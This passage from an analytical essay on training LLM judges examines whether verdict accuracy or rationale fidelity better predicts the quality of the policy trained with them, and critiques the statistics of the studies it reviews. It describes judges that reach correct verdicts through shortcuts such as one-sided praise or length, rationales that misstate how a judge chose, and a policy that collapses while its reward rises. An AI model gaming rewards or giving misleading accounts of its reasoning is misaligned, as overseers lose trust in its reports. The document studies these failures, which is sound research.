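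Each judge then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one from another model and −1 when it didn't, with a penalty for excessive length. Rewards rose steadily under both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average collapsed during training, which the reward alone did not reveal.

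Lai and colleagues also trained their own judges in two ways. One method rewarded a judge whenever its verdict was right. The other, R-Align, rewarded a judge only if its verdict was right and a second model confirmed that its rationale matched the reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 in pairs | Fidelity, same test | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 62.4 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
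| 8B, verdict only | 89.2 | 66.1 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 70.2 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 88.1 | 62.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 78.5 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it was no better overall. It improved on two tests of general chat, WildBench and Arena-Hard, but got worse at competition mathematics. R-Align produced the best policy at both sizes. Across the three tests, accuracy correlated with the policies' average scores at only 0.22 to 0.38, while fidelity correlated with them at 0.92 to 0.96.

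### How far to trust the fidelity result

One judge, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the difference between those correlations, which appear to cover only seven judges: RRM-32B and the six in the table. Recalculated from the published results without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. On HelpSteer3, the 95% interval with six judges is roughly 0 to 0.98 for accuracy and 0.3 to 0.99 for fidelity, so the data can't establish which is the better predictor among them.

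Fidelity also doesn't explain the effect of verdict-only training. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, fidelity rose on two of the three tests while the policy got slightly worse. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, fidelity fell on all three while the policy got slightly better. These changes in the policy's average are half a point or less and may well be noise. The drop from 58.1 to 57.6 is therefore weak evidence that verdict-only training damages a judge, and better evidence that 6.5 points of accuracy can fail to improve the policy.

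Another weakness of the benchmark is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. It based the references on human reviewers' comments for HelpSteer3 and on the label alone for the other two tests. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is unsurprising because it was comparing its own rationales with its own references. The R-Align judges had trained on references from the same model, so their fidelity scores may partly measure how well they learned to imitate Gemini. People checked the matching on 53 items and mostly agreed with Gemini, but they also worked from Gemini's references. These problems don't explain why the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

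*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team also from February 2026, relies more on human reasons. The researchers used GPT-5 to split HelpSteer3 reviewers' explanations into separate points. Another model then counted how many of these points appeared among a judge's own reasons, matching each reason to at most one point. In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same answer as the human reviewer. o3 cited the other answer's failure to name the product or keep to the length limit, and matched three of the reviewer's four points. o3-mini listed emoji and clear labels as strengths, and matched none.

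The study also compared training that rewards only verdicts with training that rewards reasons as well. Under verdict-only training, the share of points in the human reasons that the judge also made fell from 25% to 21%. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching human reasons, the judge made 37% of the human points, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The accuracy reward during training was nearly the same either way, so the judge could apparently get its verdicts right without checking the answers carefully.

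The two judges trained different policies. On creative writing prompts from Arena Hard, the policy scored 41.1 before RLHF, 62.0 after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1 after training with the judge that had better reasons. Even the verdict-only judge improved the score by 21 points. The 7-point difference between the two trained policies is well outside the error margins, but the 2-point difference on hard general prompts is not. The judge with better reasons was also more accurate, scoring 82.0 on JudgeBench compared with 75.7 for the verdict-only judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on reasons produces a better judge, but it doesn't isolate the value of good reasons at a given accuracy.

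A written rationale is also only indirect evidence of why a judge chose an answer. The policy receives only the reward, not the rationale. A judge may recognize the better answer for a good reason and then write a poor explanation, or choose by length and write a convincing one. Fidelity is useful only to the extent that bad explanations accompany verdicts that fail on new answers, which the collapse with RRM-32B suggests sometimes happens.

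Using a separate model to grade judges' rationales can reduce the problem of a model grading its own, but the scores remain imprecise. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges on difficult pairs and used an eighth model to check the rationales behind their correct verdicts. The share of correct verdicts it found supported ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% interval 11 to 78%) to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (75 to 100%), so even the intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap slightly. Li and colleagues did not train any policies.

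### What this implies for self-taught judges

The Self-Taught Evaluator's filter and J1's reward both check only the verdict, so both plausibly accept bad reasoning when the verdict is correct. This is an inference, because no fidelity scores appear to have been published for the Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner or J1, and the experiments with verdict-only training used Qwen models and data that included human labels.

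Filtering by verdict does remove some bad reasoning, because a judge that reasons well should reach the right verdict more often. Suppose sound reasoning matches the label with probability a, and unsound reasoning with probability b. The filter changes the odds of sound reasoning in the training data as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

If half the judgments are sound, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, then 60% of the judgments that survive the filter are sound. If the judge imitates its training data exactly, that share rises to 69% after a second round and keeps rising. But if the pairs contain an obvious clue that lets a shortcut pick the labeled answer 95% of the time, the share falls to 49% after the first round and then keeps falling slowly. The same filter can therefore improve or degrade a judge's reasoning, depending on how easily a shortcut can solve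 the training pairs.

The choice of synthetic pairs therefore matters more than their accuracy alone would suggest. Good answers to a slightly different question are harder to spot by style than deliberately bad ones, so using them should favor sound reasoning.

Reinforcement learning could make shortcuts a bigger problem for J1 than for the Self-Taught Evaluator, because it keeps adjusting the judge toward whatever earns the reward. But J1 often writes its own reference answers, which looks like better reasoning. It may learn to do this from questions with checkable answers. When two responses differ mainly in tone or helpfulness, the judge can more easily rely on one-sided praise.

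Wang, Liu and colleagues go further and argue that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because even the best models they tested matched only about 40% of the human reviewers' points. That is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since a second reviewer might also miss many of the first one's points, and a judge can give a good reason that no reviewer wrote down.

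Researchers could test this suspicion directly with fairly little work. They could run the released Self-Taught Evaluator and its Llama 3.1 seed on HelpSteer3 and compare each judge's reasons with the reviewers' original comments. If the trained judge were more accurate than the seed but matched fewer of the reviewers' reasons, it would have the same fault as the verdict-only judges. Researchers could then train a policy with each judge to see whether the fault affects the policy.
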